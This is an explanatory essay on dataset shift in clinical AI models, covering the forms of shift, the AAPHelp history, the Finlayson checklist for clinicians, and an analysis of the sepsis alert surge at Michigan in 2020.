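# Can clinicians detect dataset shift in clinical AI models?

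## What is dataset shift in a clinical model?

Dataset shift is a difference between the data developers used to build a model and the data the model receives in use. A clinical model is software that turns patient data, such as records, test results or images, into a risk score, an alert or a diagnosis. Such models are used to estimate a person's risk of heart disease, predict survival after breast cancer and find diabetic damage in photographs of the retina. Developers fit a model to data from past patients, and it works as well for new patients only if their data are similar enough. The data can shift when hospitals replace their scanners, update their record systems, change their diagnosis codes or take in different patients.

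Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the New England Journal of Medicine, argued that front-line clinicians, the nurses and doctors who use a model's output while caring for patients, should help to detect dataset shift. They use the term only for cases in which the model underperforms. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, use "data shift" for the variation itself and treat its effect on the model as a separate question. The broader usage suits a discussion of detection better, because a nurse may well notice that the ward has new monitors without knowing whether the model's performance has suffered. A dataset shift is harmful if it makes the model's output less accurate or less useful.

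### From patient to alert

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is one of the more common targets of clinical models. Suppose a hospital uses a sepsis score and a 70-year-old woman arrives with a fever. Typically, a nurse takes her temperature, a bedside monitor measures her pulse, and the laboratory measures the lactate in her blood. The monitor and the laboratory send their readings to the electronic health record, the hospital's database of patient files, and the nurse types in the temperature. A doctor or a professional coder enters her long-standing kidney disease as a code from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the standard catalogue of diagnoses.

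An interface program then looks up certain fields in the record and maps them to the model's variables. One field supplies "latest temperature", for example, and another supplies "chronic kidney disease, yes or no". The model combines the variables into a score, such as a 31% risk of sepsis. If the hospital has set a threshold of 20%, this score triggers an alert on the nurse's screen. She saw the patient, the measurements being taken and some of the data entry. She now sees the alert and perhaps the score, but not the mapping or the calculation.

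The four causes of shift that come up most often enter this path at different points.

| Upstream change | Where it enters | What happens to the data | What the clinician sees at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| New scanner, monitor or laboratory analyser | Measurement | The same patient yields a different image or number | The new machine, if it stands on the ward; seldom a small offset in its readings |
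| Update to the record software | Entry and mapping | A field moves or changes its definition, and the model receives a wrong or empty value | A new screen layout, if there is one; not the mapping |
| Change from ICD-9 to ICD-10 codes | Coding | The same illness falls under a different or differently drawn code | The codes, for those who enter them; not how the model groups them |
| New patient population | Before measurement | Every reading is correct, but the mix of patients differs | The patients, a few at a time |

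For the woman in the example, the equivalent of a new scanner is a new monitor or a new lactate test, because a sepsis score doesn't use images.

A model can also learn the staff's habits from its data. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, in *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, cite an analysis in which, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the time of the order mattered more to a predictive model than the result did. If doctors order a test only when they suspect a problem, the order itself is evidence that they were worried. If the hospital then adds that test to a standard bundle for every admission, the order no longer carries that information, and risk scores may rise for patients nobody was worried about.

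### Three forms of shift

In the usual notation, X stands for the model's inputs and Y for the outcome, here whether the patient has sepsis. P(X) is the distribution of the inputs, or how often each combination of readings occurs. P(Y) is the share of patients who have sepsis. P(Y|X), "the probability of Y given X", is the risk for a patient with a particular set of readings, which is what a risk model estimates. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how medical models degrade, sorts shifts by which of these three quantities changes.

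In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the probability of the outcome given those inputs, P(Y|X), does not. For example, a hospital might apply a model built on elderly patients to younger ones. The younger patients' typical readings are different, but any given set of readings still indicates the same risk.

In prevalence shift, which Guan and colleagues call label shift, the share of people with the disease, P(Y), changes while how the disease presents, P(X|Y), stays the same. Their example is an outbreak, in which many more people have the disease but the symptoms are the same.

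In concept shift, P(Y|X) itself changes, so the same inputs correspond to a different risk. This can happen when the definition of a disease changes. Butler and colleagues describe how the older definition of sepsis, Sepsis-2, relied on signs of inflammation, while its successor, Sepsis-3, relies on signs of failing organs. A patient with a fever but healthy organs could therefore meet the old definition but not the new one.

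The forms overlap more than their definitions suggest. Bayes' rule gives

P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) × P(Y) / P(X),

so if P(Y) doubles while P(X|Y) holds still, the risk attached to a given set of readings goes up too. New equipment fits none of the three neatly. Butler and colleagues list it under a fourth type, in which P(Y) stays put and P(X|Y) changes because the same illness now produces different data. They also think that mixtures are the normal case in healthcare.

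One statistical pattern can have several causes, which makes it harder to know how to repair a model. Butler and colleagues illustrate this with an invented sepsis model that works well at one hospital and badly at a second. Investigators find that the inputs are distributed differently at the two sites and apply the standard correction, importance weighting, which gives more weight to past patients who more closely resemble the new ones. This barely helps, because the hospitals use different monitors that would give different readings for the same patient. The right remedy is to calibrate the measurements.

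Suppose the average recorded temperature on a ward rises by half a degree. More patients may have infections, new thermometers may read high, or nurses short of time may be measuring only people who look ill. Staff can't tell which from the temperatures alone, and each cause calls for a different response. More infections may require no repair, but faulty thermometers need correcting, and a change in who gets measured needs a rule for staff or a retrained model. A nurse who unpacked the new thermometers would know about the change, which the temperature data don't show. Diagnosis codes can be ambiguous in the same way. COVID-19 had no ICD-10 code of its own until April 2020, and hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome, so pneumonia counts from those months reflect both a new disease and the lack of a code for it.

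All of these shifts occur across many patients. Guan and colleagues distinguish them from anomalies, such as a single absurd laboratory value or an unreadable image, which can produce a confident wrong answer for one person without changing the overall distribution. This distinction matters especially for clinicians because they see patients one at a time, which makes an anomaly much easier to notice than a shift.

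### When a shift does harm

Whether a shift is harmful depends partly on how accuracy is measured. Suppose the sepsis model gives only two scores, 31% to patients above the threshold and 3% to everyone else, and that 100 of 1,000 patients have sepsis.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| No alert | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 80 of 260, or 31%. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. It is good here because 31% of the patients who scored 31% have sepsis, as do 20 of the 740 others (about 3%).

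The last measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), describes how well the model ranks patients. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. The septic patient has the higher score in 80 × 720 = 57,600 of them, and 28,800 are ties, so the AUROC is (57,600 + 14,400) / 90,000 = 0.80.

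If the same model is used at a hospital where 20% of patients have sepsis, with the same symptoms, the change is a pure prevalence shift. Among 1,000 patients, there are now 160 correct alerts and 160 false ones. Sensitivity is still 80% and the AUROC is still 0.80, while positive predictive value rises to 50%. The model's calibration has failed even though these measures look good. Half of the patients with a score of 31% are septic, so a doctor who takes the score literally will underestimate the risk. If prevalence falls to 5% instead, about one alert in six is correct (40 of 230), and the model looks worse to the nurse who answers the alerts, although it ranks patients exactly as before.

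Guan and colleagues report a study that followed seven models of acute kidney injury for nine years. The models' ranking of patients stayed stable, but their calibration drifted because the rate of kidney injury and its relation to the inputs had both changed.

Other shifts do no damage. If a model estimates P(Y|X) correctly for both young and old patients, its scores remain just as accurate when the ward's patients become younger. They become less reliable if the developers had few young patients to learn from. A slight offset in a thermometer may leave every patient on the same side of the threshold. Guan and colleagues summarise a study of 1.83 million hospital discharge records from Maryland, in which models that predicted death in hospital could remain effective for more than a year after training, with a gradual decline later. Butler and colleagues add that it may be unclear in advance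 which variations a given model is sensitive to. Someone who reports every upstream change will therefore raise many false alarms, and a slow decline may go unreported because no single day looks different from the one before.

### AAPHelp in Leeds and Copenhagen

The problem is about as old as computer diagnosis. AAPHelp was a program for finding the cause of acute abdominal pain, which Tim de Dombal's group developed at the University of Leeds. Clinicians filled in a structured paper form, and staff entered the answers into a computer that, as Wong, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Déjà vu in healthcare AI*, describe it, weighed 4.7 tonnes and could take 20 minutes over a case. The output was a list of possible diagnoses with a probability for each. The method was naive Bayes, which treats the findings as independent of one another within each disease:

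P(disease | findings) ∝ P(disease) × P(finding 1 | disease) × P(finding 2 | disease) × …

Both kinds of term on the right came from records of real patients, so the program had the local frequency and presentation of each disease built into it.

In 1971 the group tested AAPHelp on 304 patients at the General Infirmary in Leeds. It gave the correct diagnosis in 91.8% of cases, compared with 79.6% for the most senior clinician who saw each patient. Five years later its accuracy in Copenhagen was reportedly 65%. Both of the program's figures appear in a 2024 New England Journal of Medicine article by Lea and Jones, which is quoted in the newsletter post *Algorithms May Not Work on Diverse Populations in All Cultures*. Lilford, who later worked with de Dombal in Leeds, gives the same figures, rounded, in *A Fascinating and Perceptive Slant on ‘Big Data’, Machine Learning*, and cites a 1976 chapter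 by Bjerregaard and colleagues for the Copenhagen result.

Lea and Jones attribute the drop to the data, and their reasons cover most forms of shift. Common causes of abdominal pain presented differently in the two cities. Pancreatitis was one of them, possibly because drinking habits differed. People also described their pain in different words. The Leeds data left out patients with salpingitis (inflammation of the fallopian tubes) or urinary stones because they took another route through the hospital, whereas the Copenhagen group included them. A program with no entry for a disease cannot diagnose it, however typical the case. Hasman adds in his 1999 commentary, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, that referral policy affects how often each disease reaches the hospital, and that clinicians elsewhere interpreted the terms on the form differently, which he thought could make the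 program dangerous to use.

De Dombal's group and researchers at Bispebjerg Hospital found the failure through a planned test, in which they tried the program in a new place and compared its answers with the final diagnoses. The test did not depend on ward doctors noticing the failure, and there is some reason to doubt that they would have. Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, tested a Bayesian program for abdominal pain on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals and found that the clinicians themselves were right 65% of the time. The hospitals were different and the comparison is rough, but a program that errs about as often as the doctors around it does not stand out as broken unless someone counts its errors.

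The drop in Copenhagen was not an isolated case. In *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain*, Liu, Wyatt and colleagues (2006) compared tests at the site of development with tests at independent centres. They used the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result among the ill divided by the odds among the well. For the sepsis table above, it is (80/20) ÷ (180/720) = 16. The ratio was 8.2 times higher at the site of development (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 14.7). Dividing 16 by 8.2 gives about 2, not far above the 1 of a useless test. Dataset shift may not account for all of that gap, since Liu and colleagues also found results about three times better when developers evaluated their own tools.

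Wong and colleagues report that the Leeds group responded by training later versions of AAPHelp on larger and more varied data from several countries, and that the differences between sites became much smaller in studies with more than 15,000 patients. At one Scottish centre, the program's accuracy still fell from 78% to 55% over 15 years. It had been more accurate than every clinician and ended up less accurate than the average resident doctor. Susan Clamp, one of the original researchers, recalls that users gradually stopped consulting it about obvious cases. If so, AAPHelp may have been no worse for any given patient at the end than at the beginning, and the doctors had changed P(X) themselves by choosing which patients to use it for. Her observation is unpublished, however, and the residents' own accuracy held steady over the same years. If they were diagnosing the same harder cases,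 we would expect their accuracy to have fallen too.

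## What does the argument say clinicians can notice?

A planned test, rather than the doctors on the wards, exposed AAPHelp's failure in Copenhagen. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson and colleagues want ward staff to help detect such failures. They note that clinicians are generally responsible for identifying and reporting problems with the tools they use, and ask whether clinicians are prepared to do this for AI. Their letter is a proposal made up of a few paragraphs of argument and a long table, with no survey or experiment. Its central claim is that recognising and mitigating shift takes "both vigilant clinicians and sound technical oversight".

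Under this argument, clinicians should notice when a model's predictions differ from their own judgment, and often ask whether something about their own practice is unusual or has recently changed. The AI governance committee, the hospital group that approves, monitors and can switch off clinical models, handles the technical part. It has to make reporting easy, let people know that their concerns have been registered, and set up monitoring and updating. The University of Michigan's committee, chaired by one of the letter's eight signatories, switched off a sepsis model in April 2020 because of spurious alerts. This is the letter's only example of a hospital detecting dataset shift that affected a model it was using.

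### Fourteen questions

The table is a checklist of 14 questions. Three concern technology: new devices, new coding or documentation practices, and new record software. Six concern population and setting: demographics, the type of clinic, treatments, disease incidence, seasons, and unforeseen events such as a new disease. Five concern behaviour: payment incentives, patients' habits, clinical practice, medical nomenclature, and the AI's effect on its users. Each question comes with an example, a way for the committee to recognise the problem, a task for front-line clinicians, and a remedy, which is usually to retrain or recalibrate the model.

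Behaviour is the least obvious of these headings, because the data can shift while the machines and the diseases stay the same. In their supplement, Finlayson and colleagues cite a study by Gohil and colleagues of new sepsis codes and payment groups in the US Medicare and Medicaid programmes. Diagnoses of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold, effectively overnight, while reported mortality among these patients fell, as one would expect if hospitals had started to record sepsis in milder cases. Finlayson and colleagues also cite Winkler and colleagues, who tested a commercial melanoma-detection program on images of the same skin lesions with and without surgical pen marks. Its specificity (the share of harmless lesions it correctly cleared) differed by up to 40%. A dermatologist who marks lesions before photographing them may therefore get different answers from a family doctor who doesn't.

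The clinicians' tasks depend on being with patients. They involve noticing either an upstream change, meaning a change in equipment, software, coding, patients or practice that alters the model's inputs, or an output signal, meaning a visible change in the model's results, such as more alerts or scores that contradict clinical judgment. Someone with access to the hospital's data could do most of the committee's tasks from an office. Those tasks include comparing new devices with those the model is meant to work with, reviewing variable mappings before a software update, and running a model in a new clinic with its output hidden from staff before anyone relies on it.

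| What the clinician must notice | Checklist topics | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream change | Devices; coding and documentation; demographics; unforeseen events; payment incentives; patient behaviour; clinical practice; nomenclature | 8 |
| Output signal | Type of clinic; treatments; disease incidence; seasons | 4 |
| Both | Record software | 1 |
| Their own over-reliance | Effect of the AI on its users | 1 |

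One or two placements are debatable. For example, clinicians should flag models that "may be affected" by unforeseen events. This task counts as upstream here because clinicians need to notice the event and can do so before any score looks odd. Upstream changes would still be the largest category if this task were moved.

The letter uses "dataset shift" only for cases where a model underperforms, so most of the tasks it gives clinicians involve looking for possible causes of shift rather than shift itself. For example, if a nurse reports a new documentation template, the committee still has to check whether the change has made the model underperform.

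The output tasks are hard because clinicians should flag models that overpredict or underpredict risk after changes in treatments, incidence or seasons, but nobody can tell from a score alone that it is too high. Clinicians would need an outcome signal, meaning evidence from what later happens to patients, and none of the 14 tasks includes following patients up. Suppose a nurse followed up 20 patients, each with a predicted sepsis risk of 31%. About six should turn out to have sepsis if the model is well calibrated, and about ten if the true risk has risen to 50%. But even with a well-calibrated model, ten or more would have sepsis about 6% of the time by chance, and the nurse might need weeks to meet 20 such patients. The committee's matching task for new treatments is to monitor accuracy and calibration, so it would be measuring what clinicians are supposed to sense. Clinicians can probably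 contribute more by noticing upstream changes, as the nurse who unpacked the new thermometers could.

The remaining output task is to flag models whose results seem "less sensible" in a new setting, such as an outpatient clinic. This depends on the clinician noticing that the model disagrees with her judgment, but either could be wrong. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it a benign cyst, while an AI tool marks it as highly suspicious. She may be right, or she may be about to miss a cancer. A model that never disagreed with its users would be of little use to them, so a single disagreement is almost no evidence of dataset shift. An increase in disagreements would be better evidence, but to notice one she would have to remember how often they used to happen.

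The last task on the list is to "remain vigilant for cognitive biases", chiefly automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. The letter's example is software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. According to the supplement, it appeared to help radiologists in preliminary studies, but in some later analyses they performed worse with it. A brief from AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes a related problem called vigilance decrement. If a model rarely makes errors, clinicians may become less watchful over time and miss the few it does make. It is odd to rely on clinicians to watch for this in themselves, since those who have stopped checking may not notice.

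### What has to be true

Finlayson and colleagues don't set out their case as a chain of premises, but it needs something like the following:

1. Clinicians meet changes before the people who maintain the model hear of them.
2. They know what is normal, so they can tell that something has changed.
3. They can connect the change to a particular model.
4. They will report it.
5. Someone will act on the report.

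A change that a clinician is supposed to catch can get lost at any of these five steps. If each step worked 80% of the time (an invented figure, for illustration), independently of the others, only about a third of changes would lead to action (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

The studies in the supplement support the claim that upstream changes happen and can spoil a model, which is more basic than any of these premises. Researchers established this by analysing data, and none of the studies, as Finlayson and colleagues describe them, tested whether clinicians noticed a shift. The Michigan case supports the fifth premise, since a committee did act. The letter also presents the case as an example of predictions clashing with clinical judgment. It doesn't say who raised the alarm or what they had seen, and the rest of the argument is assumption.

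Clinicians could plausibly be the first to encounter a change such as a new ward monitor, but this is much less likely for a changed setting inside a machine. In *Shift Happens*, Halamka and Cerrato describe how the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, tried a vendor's program for detecting strokes on CT scans. The program found only one of ten patients known to have had a stroke. Mayo's medical physicists had cut the radiation dose to 25% of the industry standard, which changed the noise in the images, and the vendor had not trained the program on such images. The physicists knew about the lower dose, but an emergency doctor might not have. In any case, the failure was exposed by testing the program on patients already known to have had strokes.

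Even a change that many clinicians encounter can go unnoticed. For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025), Owens, Griffen and Damaraju interviewed 21 people who work on clinical AI or study it. One, a computer scientist, recalled a hospital laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months, until a researcher remarked that the data made no sense. Most participants could describe a model that had failed, and in nearly all of these examples someone had discovered the decline by chance or through an ad hoc check. Some also said clinical staff had spotted tools that didn't work as intended and told the developers. These are recollections from a small group, but they suggest that clinicians sometimes catch failures and that hospitals can't rely on them to do so.

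Knowing what is normal for a model depends partly on how many cases a clinician sees. One interviewee imagined a tool that works badly for middle-aged Muslim women. A nurse notices one bad result, and another nurse noticed something similar the year before, but each takes it for a one-off because neither sees many such patients. Both nurses know what is normal for a patient but lack a sense of what is normal for the model across hundreds of patients.

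Individual clinicians have no basis for noticing some shifts. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) describes a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that estimates the risk of suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt within 30 days. In the model's first year, staff had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one who went on to have either. In February 2021 the number jumped to 136 because the hospital had begun to apply the model to a much broader population. Among the original kind of patient, it stayed at about 22. Clinicians who had used the model from the start would therefore have seen little difference, and those in newly included clinics had no earlier experience of it, so the jump is visible only when the two groups are combined.

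### Knowing what the model takes as input

Connecting a change to a model is the hardest step, because it takes knowledge that clinical training doesn't provide. Clinicians can do three of the eight upstream tasks without knowing how any model works. They can report new ways of acquiring data, new documentation practices or unfamiliar patient groups, although they still need some idea of which changes are worth reporting. The other five tasks require knowledge of the models. To flag "models that depend on diagnostic codes", for instance, clinicians have to know which models those are.

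The relevant change can be as small as one word. In Halamka and Cerrato's example, an update replaces "fever" with "pyrexia" in a drop-down menu, and the entry may then no longer map to the variable that a sepsis model uses for raised temperature. A nurse would see the new word at once, but it means the same thing to her, so she has no reason to mention it unless she knows that a model uses that field and how it processes the entry.

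Clinicians ask for this kind of knowledge. In *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, a study of tools that warn when patients are deteriorating, participants said they needed to understand how the predictors a model includes or leaves out affect it. Oncology nurses in *Perception of AI Symptom Models in Oncology Nursing* wanted to know what had triggered an alert. Some clinicians may not know that a model is there. In *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024) say that users need, among other things, greater awareness of the models embedded in record systems before hospitals can depend on their reports. In *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026) hypothesizes that many clinicians couldn't tell when a model is operating outside the conditions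 in which its developers validated it, and says that no validated test of such skills exists.

US regulators tried to supply some of the missing information. According to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*, the HTI-1 rule, first proposed in April 2023, was to give clinical users a consistent baseline of facts about the predictive algorithms in certified record software. The later HTI-5 rule, published on 28 October 2026 and effective from 28 December, removes the requirement to provide these facts, as National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* explains. Vendors may still owe some information under hospital contracts or other laws, but a nurse who wants to know whether a model reads the temperature field will depend more on her hospital and its vendor to tell her.

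A hospital could avoid much of this problem by having clinicians report certain kinds of changes and having the committee, which should have a list of models and their inputs, match those changes to models. Better still, the committee could tell each ward which changes matter for the models it uses. This division of work makes the third premise much easier to satisfy, but it also produces more reports that turn out not to matter.

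Finlayson and colleagues seem aware that clinicians can't be counted on to report problems either, since they tell committees to make reporting easy and to respond to reports. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, a paper on reporting normal scans without a radiologist, warns that adverse-event reports are probably not enough to monitor such tools because people seldom file them for medical devices.

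### A weak claim and a strong one

If successfully detecting shift requires both clinicians and technical oversight, then clinicians are necessary but not sufficient. That goes beyond the weak claim that clinicians add a useful signal to whatever else a hospital does to detect shift, but it falls well short of the strong claim that clinicians can be relied on to detect it. Finlayson and colleagues do not quite make either claim.

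The weak claim has plenty of support. Davis, Walsh and Matheny think users may identify a failing tool before performance monitors do, and can also say when an accurate tool has stopped being useful. AHRQ wants hospitals to monitor the model's performance and give front-line staff a way to flag worrying outputs. Five radiology societies say in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* that users should expect drift, and that monitoring should include re-evaluating every model at least once a year.

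Davis, Embí and Matheny accept the weak claim but give clinicians a smaller role than Finlayson and colleagues do. They rank user reports behind three other defences: designing models that are less sensitive to shift, having a team look out for planned changes, and monitoring the data automatically. They value user reports as a stopgap when something breaks suddenly, such as a mapping that everyone missed after an update, but say reports should otherwise be a "last resort". They object mainly because, by the time users notice a problem, patients may already have been at risk and the users may have lost trust in the model.

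The strong claim tends to appear as an assumption behind rules. Toro-Tobon and colleagues say that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. They say this assumes clinicians can reliably detect errors while caring for patients. *The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities, describes human oversight as a legal obligation that involves staff recognising unreliable outputs. Medical Protection's *News and views* concedes that most current frameworks, including its own, have a clinician supervise and sign off AI outputs.

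These rules concern single outputs, so they could work even if nobody detected the shift itself. A doctor who caught every wrong output would protect her patients from a harmful shift without knowing that one had occurred. She would need time and some way of judging each case without the model. For a thyroid nodule, she can look at the ultrasound image herself, but she may have nothing comparable for checking a score meant to warn of sepsis before the signs are clear.

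Critics also doubt that she will have the time. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Who's really in the loop*, argue that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce the review to a cursory approval. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, warn against relying too heavily on human vigilance. A legal expert interviewed by Owens and colleagues compared this to a football team that sends everyone off the pitch except the goalkeeper. These are arguments and opinions, and none of them measures how often clinicians miss a failing model. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* makes a narrower point that doesn't depend on how attentive anyone is: it is unreasonable to hold an endoscopist solely responsible for a system when she can't inspect its training data, alter its updates or detect drift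 independently.

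## Did nurses detect dataset shift at the University of Michigan in 2020?

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that the University of Michigan paused its sepsis model's alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. Finlayson and colleagues, writing earlier, don't say who first noticed the trouble with the model. The pause came between three and four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient. The hospital was using the Epic Sepsis Model, which comes with Epic Systems' record software. Every 15 minutes, the model gave each patient a score from 0 to 100, intended as the percentage chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. Michigan's wards used an alert threshold of 6.

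Karandeep Singh, who chaired the hospital's AI governance committee in 2021, is an author of both the letter and the later paper. In the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, he said that nurses had reported a rise in alerts to levels that "felt untenable". This complaint is about the number of alerts, which a nurse can notice without knowing whether any of them are correct. The nurses may also have found that the alerts clashed with their own judgment, as Finlayson and colleagues imply, since someone who keeps being sent to patients without sepsis has good reason to complain about the number of alerts. But neither Singh nor his co-authors say how many nurses complained, when they started, or whether any of them said the alerts were wrong.

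### Alerts at 24 hospitals

Wong, Cao and colleagues checked the nurses' impression against the number of alerts. They collected the model's scores from 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's, between November 2019 and April 2020, and aligned each hospital's data to the date of its first COVID-19 case. They counted an alert whenever a patient's score reached 6, up to one per patient per day.

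They then compared the week that began 21 days before the first case with the week that began 21 days after it. Alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, even though the number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Michigan's pause coincided with the increase, so the nurses were almost certainly right that alerts had gone up.

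The increase probably felt larger than 43% to nurses on the ward, because their workload depends on the share of patients who trigger alerts, which more than doubled, from 9% to 21%. A nurse who always looks after five patients and gets every alert about them would have gone from about one alert every two days to about one a day. The hospital-wide total matters more to a team that answers alerts from every ward.

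Wong, Cao and colleagues say the share could have risen because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and because the remaining patients were sicker on average. The cancellations cannot explain the whole rise. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts spread over the remaining 6,634 patients would come to only 14%. Sending healthier patients home also can't add 410 alerts a day, so those must have come from patients with higher scores, whether they had COVID-19 or were unusually ill with something else.

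This first version of Epic's model used fixed coefficients, so the same readings always gave the same score. Unless someone had changed the software or how the data were mapped, the rise in alerts per patient means the distribution of inputs, P(X), had changed. That is a dataset shift in the broad sense, and the nurses noticed its effect on the model's output. It is much harder to establish whether the shift was harmful.

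### Were the extra alerts wrong?

Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy. They say only that the increase "could have resulted from dataset shift", by which they mean a change that worsens performance. This is more cautious than the letter Singh had co-signed four months earlier, which presents the failure as a fact.

The model had been inaccurate well before the pandemic. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Its AUROC was 0.63, not far above chance. At the threshold of 6, it flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, of which 843 involved sepsis (a positive predictive value of 12%). It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 hospitalisations with sepsis (a sensitivity of 33%). If false alerts alone were enough to make nurses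 complain, they already had reason to in 2019, though some may have complained then without getting the alerts paused.

The number of alerts says very little about how accuracy changed in 2020. As a rough illustration, suppose 12% of the 953 daily alerts before the pandemic were correct, or about 115. If the later total consisted of similar alerts plus 410 false ones, the positive predictive value would have fallen to 8% (115 of 1,363). If half of the extra alerts were correct, it would have risen to 23% (320 of 1,363). The wards would have seen a 43% increase either way. (The 12% comes from whole hospitalisations at one hospital, so these figures show only how wide the range is.)

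Some evidence suggests that many of the extra alerts were for very ill people. Wong, Cao and colleagues cite an evaluation in which more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave went on to need intensive care or died. Little, Rubin-Miller and colleagues at Epic also found, in *Sepsis Mortality Rates are Higher in Patients Hospitalized for COVID-19* (2020), that patients admitted with COVID-19 were 22% more likely to develop sepsis than patients admitted with influenza in earlier seasons. However, Epic sells the model, and its comparison doesn't show how COVID-19 patients differed from the usual mix of patients on Michigan's wards.

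Other evidence suggests the model may have become less accurate. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker people. The study compared hospitals with one another, but if the same pattern holds within one hospital over time, an influx of sicker patients in 2020 would have lowered the model's accuracy.

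Finlayson and colleagues name two mechanisms. One is a change in patients' demographic characteristics, which on its own would be covariate shift. The other is a change in the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which is concept shift. A fever could now come from the coronavirus instead of a bacterial infection, so the same temperature indicated a lower risk of bacterial sepsis. Both mechanisms are plausible and could have occurred together, but the letter contains no data from Michigan showing how much either contributed.

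They also write "bacterial sepsis", which matters because a coronavirus infection can itself cause sepsis. An alert for such a patient is correct if the target is sepsis from any infection but false if the target is bacterial sepsis. Wong, Cao and colleagues point out that many hospitals built their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infection, so even accurate alerts might not have been useful for patients with COVID-19. Nurses could judge this loss of usefulness better than someone reading accuracy figures, and their complaint is some evidence of this harm, though the study didn't measure alert fatigue.

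To find out whether the alerts had become less accurate, reviewers would need to read patients' charts from before and after the first COVID-19 cases, decide who had sepsis and what caused it, and compare their decisions with the model's stored scores. They would have to include patients who triggered no alert to calculate sensitivity. In *Prevalence, Clinical Characteristics, and Outcomes of Sepsis*, Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2022) reviewed charts in this way for 200 randomly selected COVID-19 patients at four Massachusetts hospitals, separating sepsis caused by the coronavirus from sepsis caused by other pathogens.

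With scores and diagnoses for both periods, two comparisons would largely separate the explanations.

| Explanation for the extra alerts | Risk of sepsis among patients with the same score | Risk of sepsis among patients with the same readings |
|---|---|---|
| As accurate as before, but too many | Same as before | Same as before |
| Covariate shift towards patients whom the model scores badly | Different | Same as before |
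| Concept shift, such as a new meaning for fever | Different | Different |

The second comparison is harder because few patients have the same temperature, pulse and laboratory results. Reviewers would have to group similar patients or adjust for the differences statistically, and use the same definition of sepsis for both periods.

### A control chart for the same weeks

Could statistical monitoring, meaning automatic tests for changes across many patients, have detected the increase sooner? A simple method is the control chart. Analysts average a number over some ordinary weeks, add three standard deviations, and investigate any later week that exceeds this limit. Wong, Cao and colleagues publish weekly figures for the 24 hospitals combined, enough to draw such a chart after the fact.

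The eight weeks before the first case can serve as the baseline. The share of patients who triggered an alert averaged 9.03% in those weeks, with a standard deviation of 0.43 percentage points, so the limit is 9.03 + 3 × 0.43 ≈ 10.3%. Alerts per day averaged 920.6, with a standard deviation of 42.2, so the limit is 920.6 + 3 × 42.2 ≈ 1,047.

| Days since first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients alerting | Above its limit |
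|---|---|---|---|---|
| −7 to −1 | 10,189 | 894 | 8.8% | Neither |
| 0 to 6 | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% | Neither |
| 7 to 13 | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% | Share |
| 14 to 20 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% | Share |
| 21 to 27 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% | Share and count |
| 28 to 34 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 22.8% | Share and count |

The share crosses its limit two weeks before the count does. However, the count for days 14 to 20 is only five alerts short of its limit. Dividing by eight instead of seven when calculating the standard deviation lowers that limit to 1,039, which the count exceeds. The share's lead is therefore one or two weeks, depending on the divisor.

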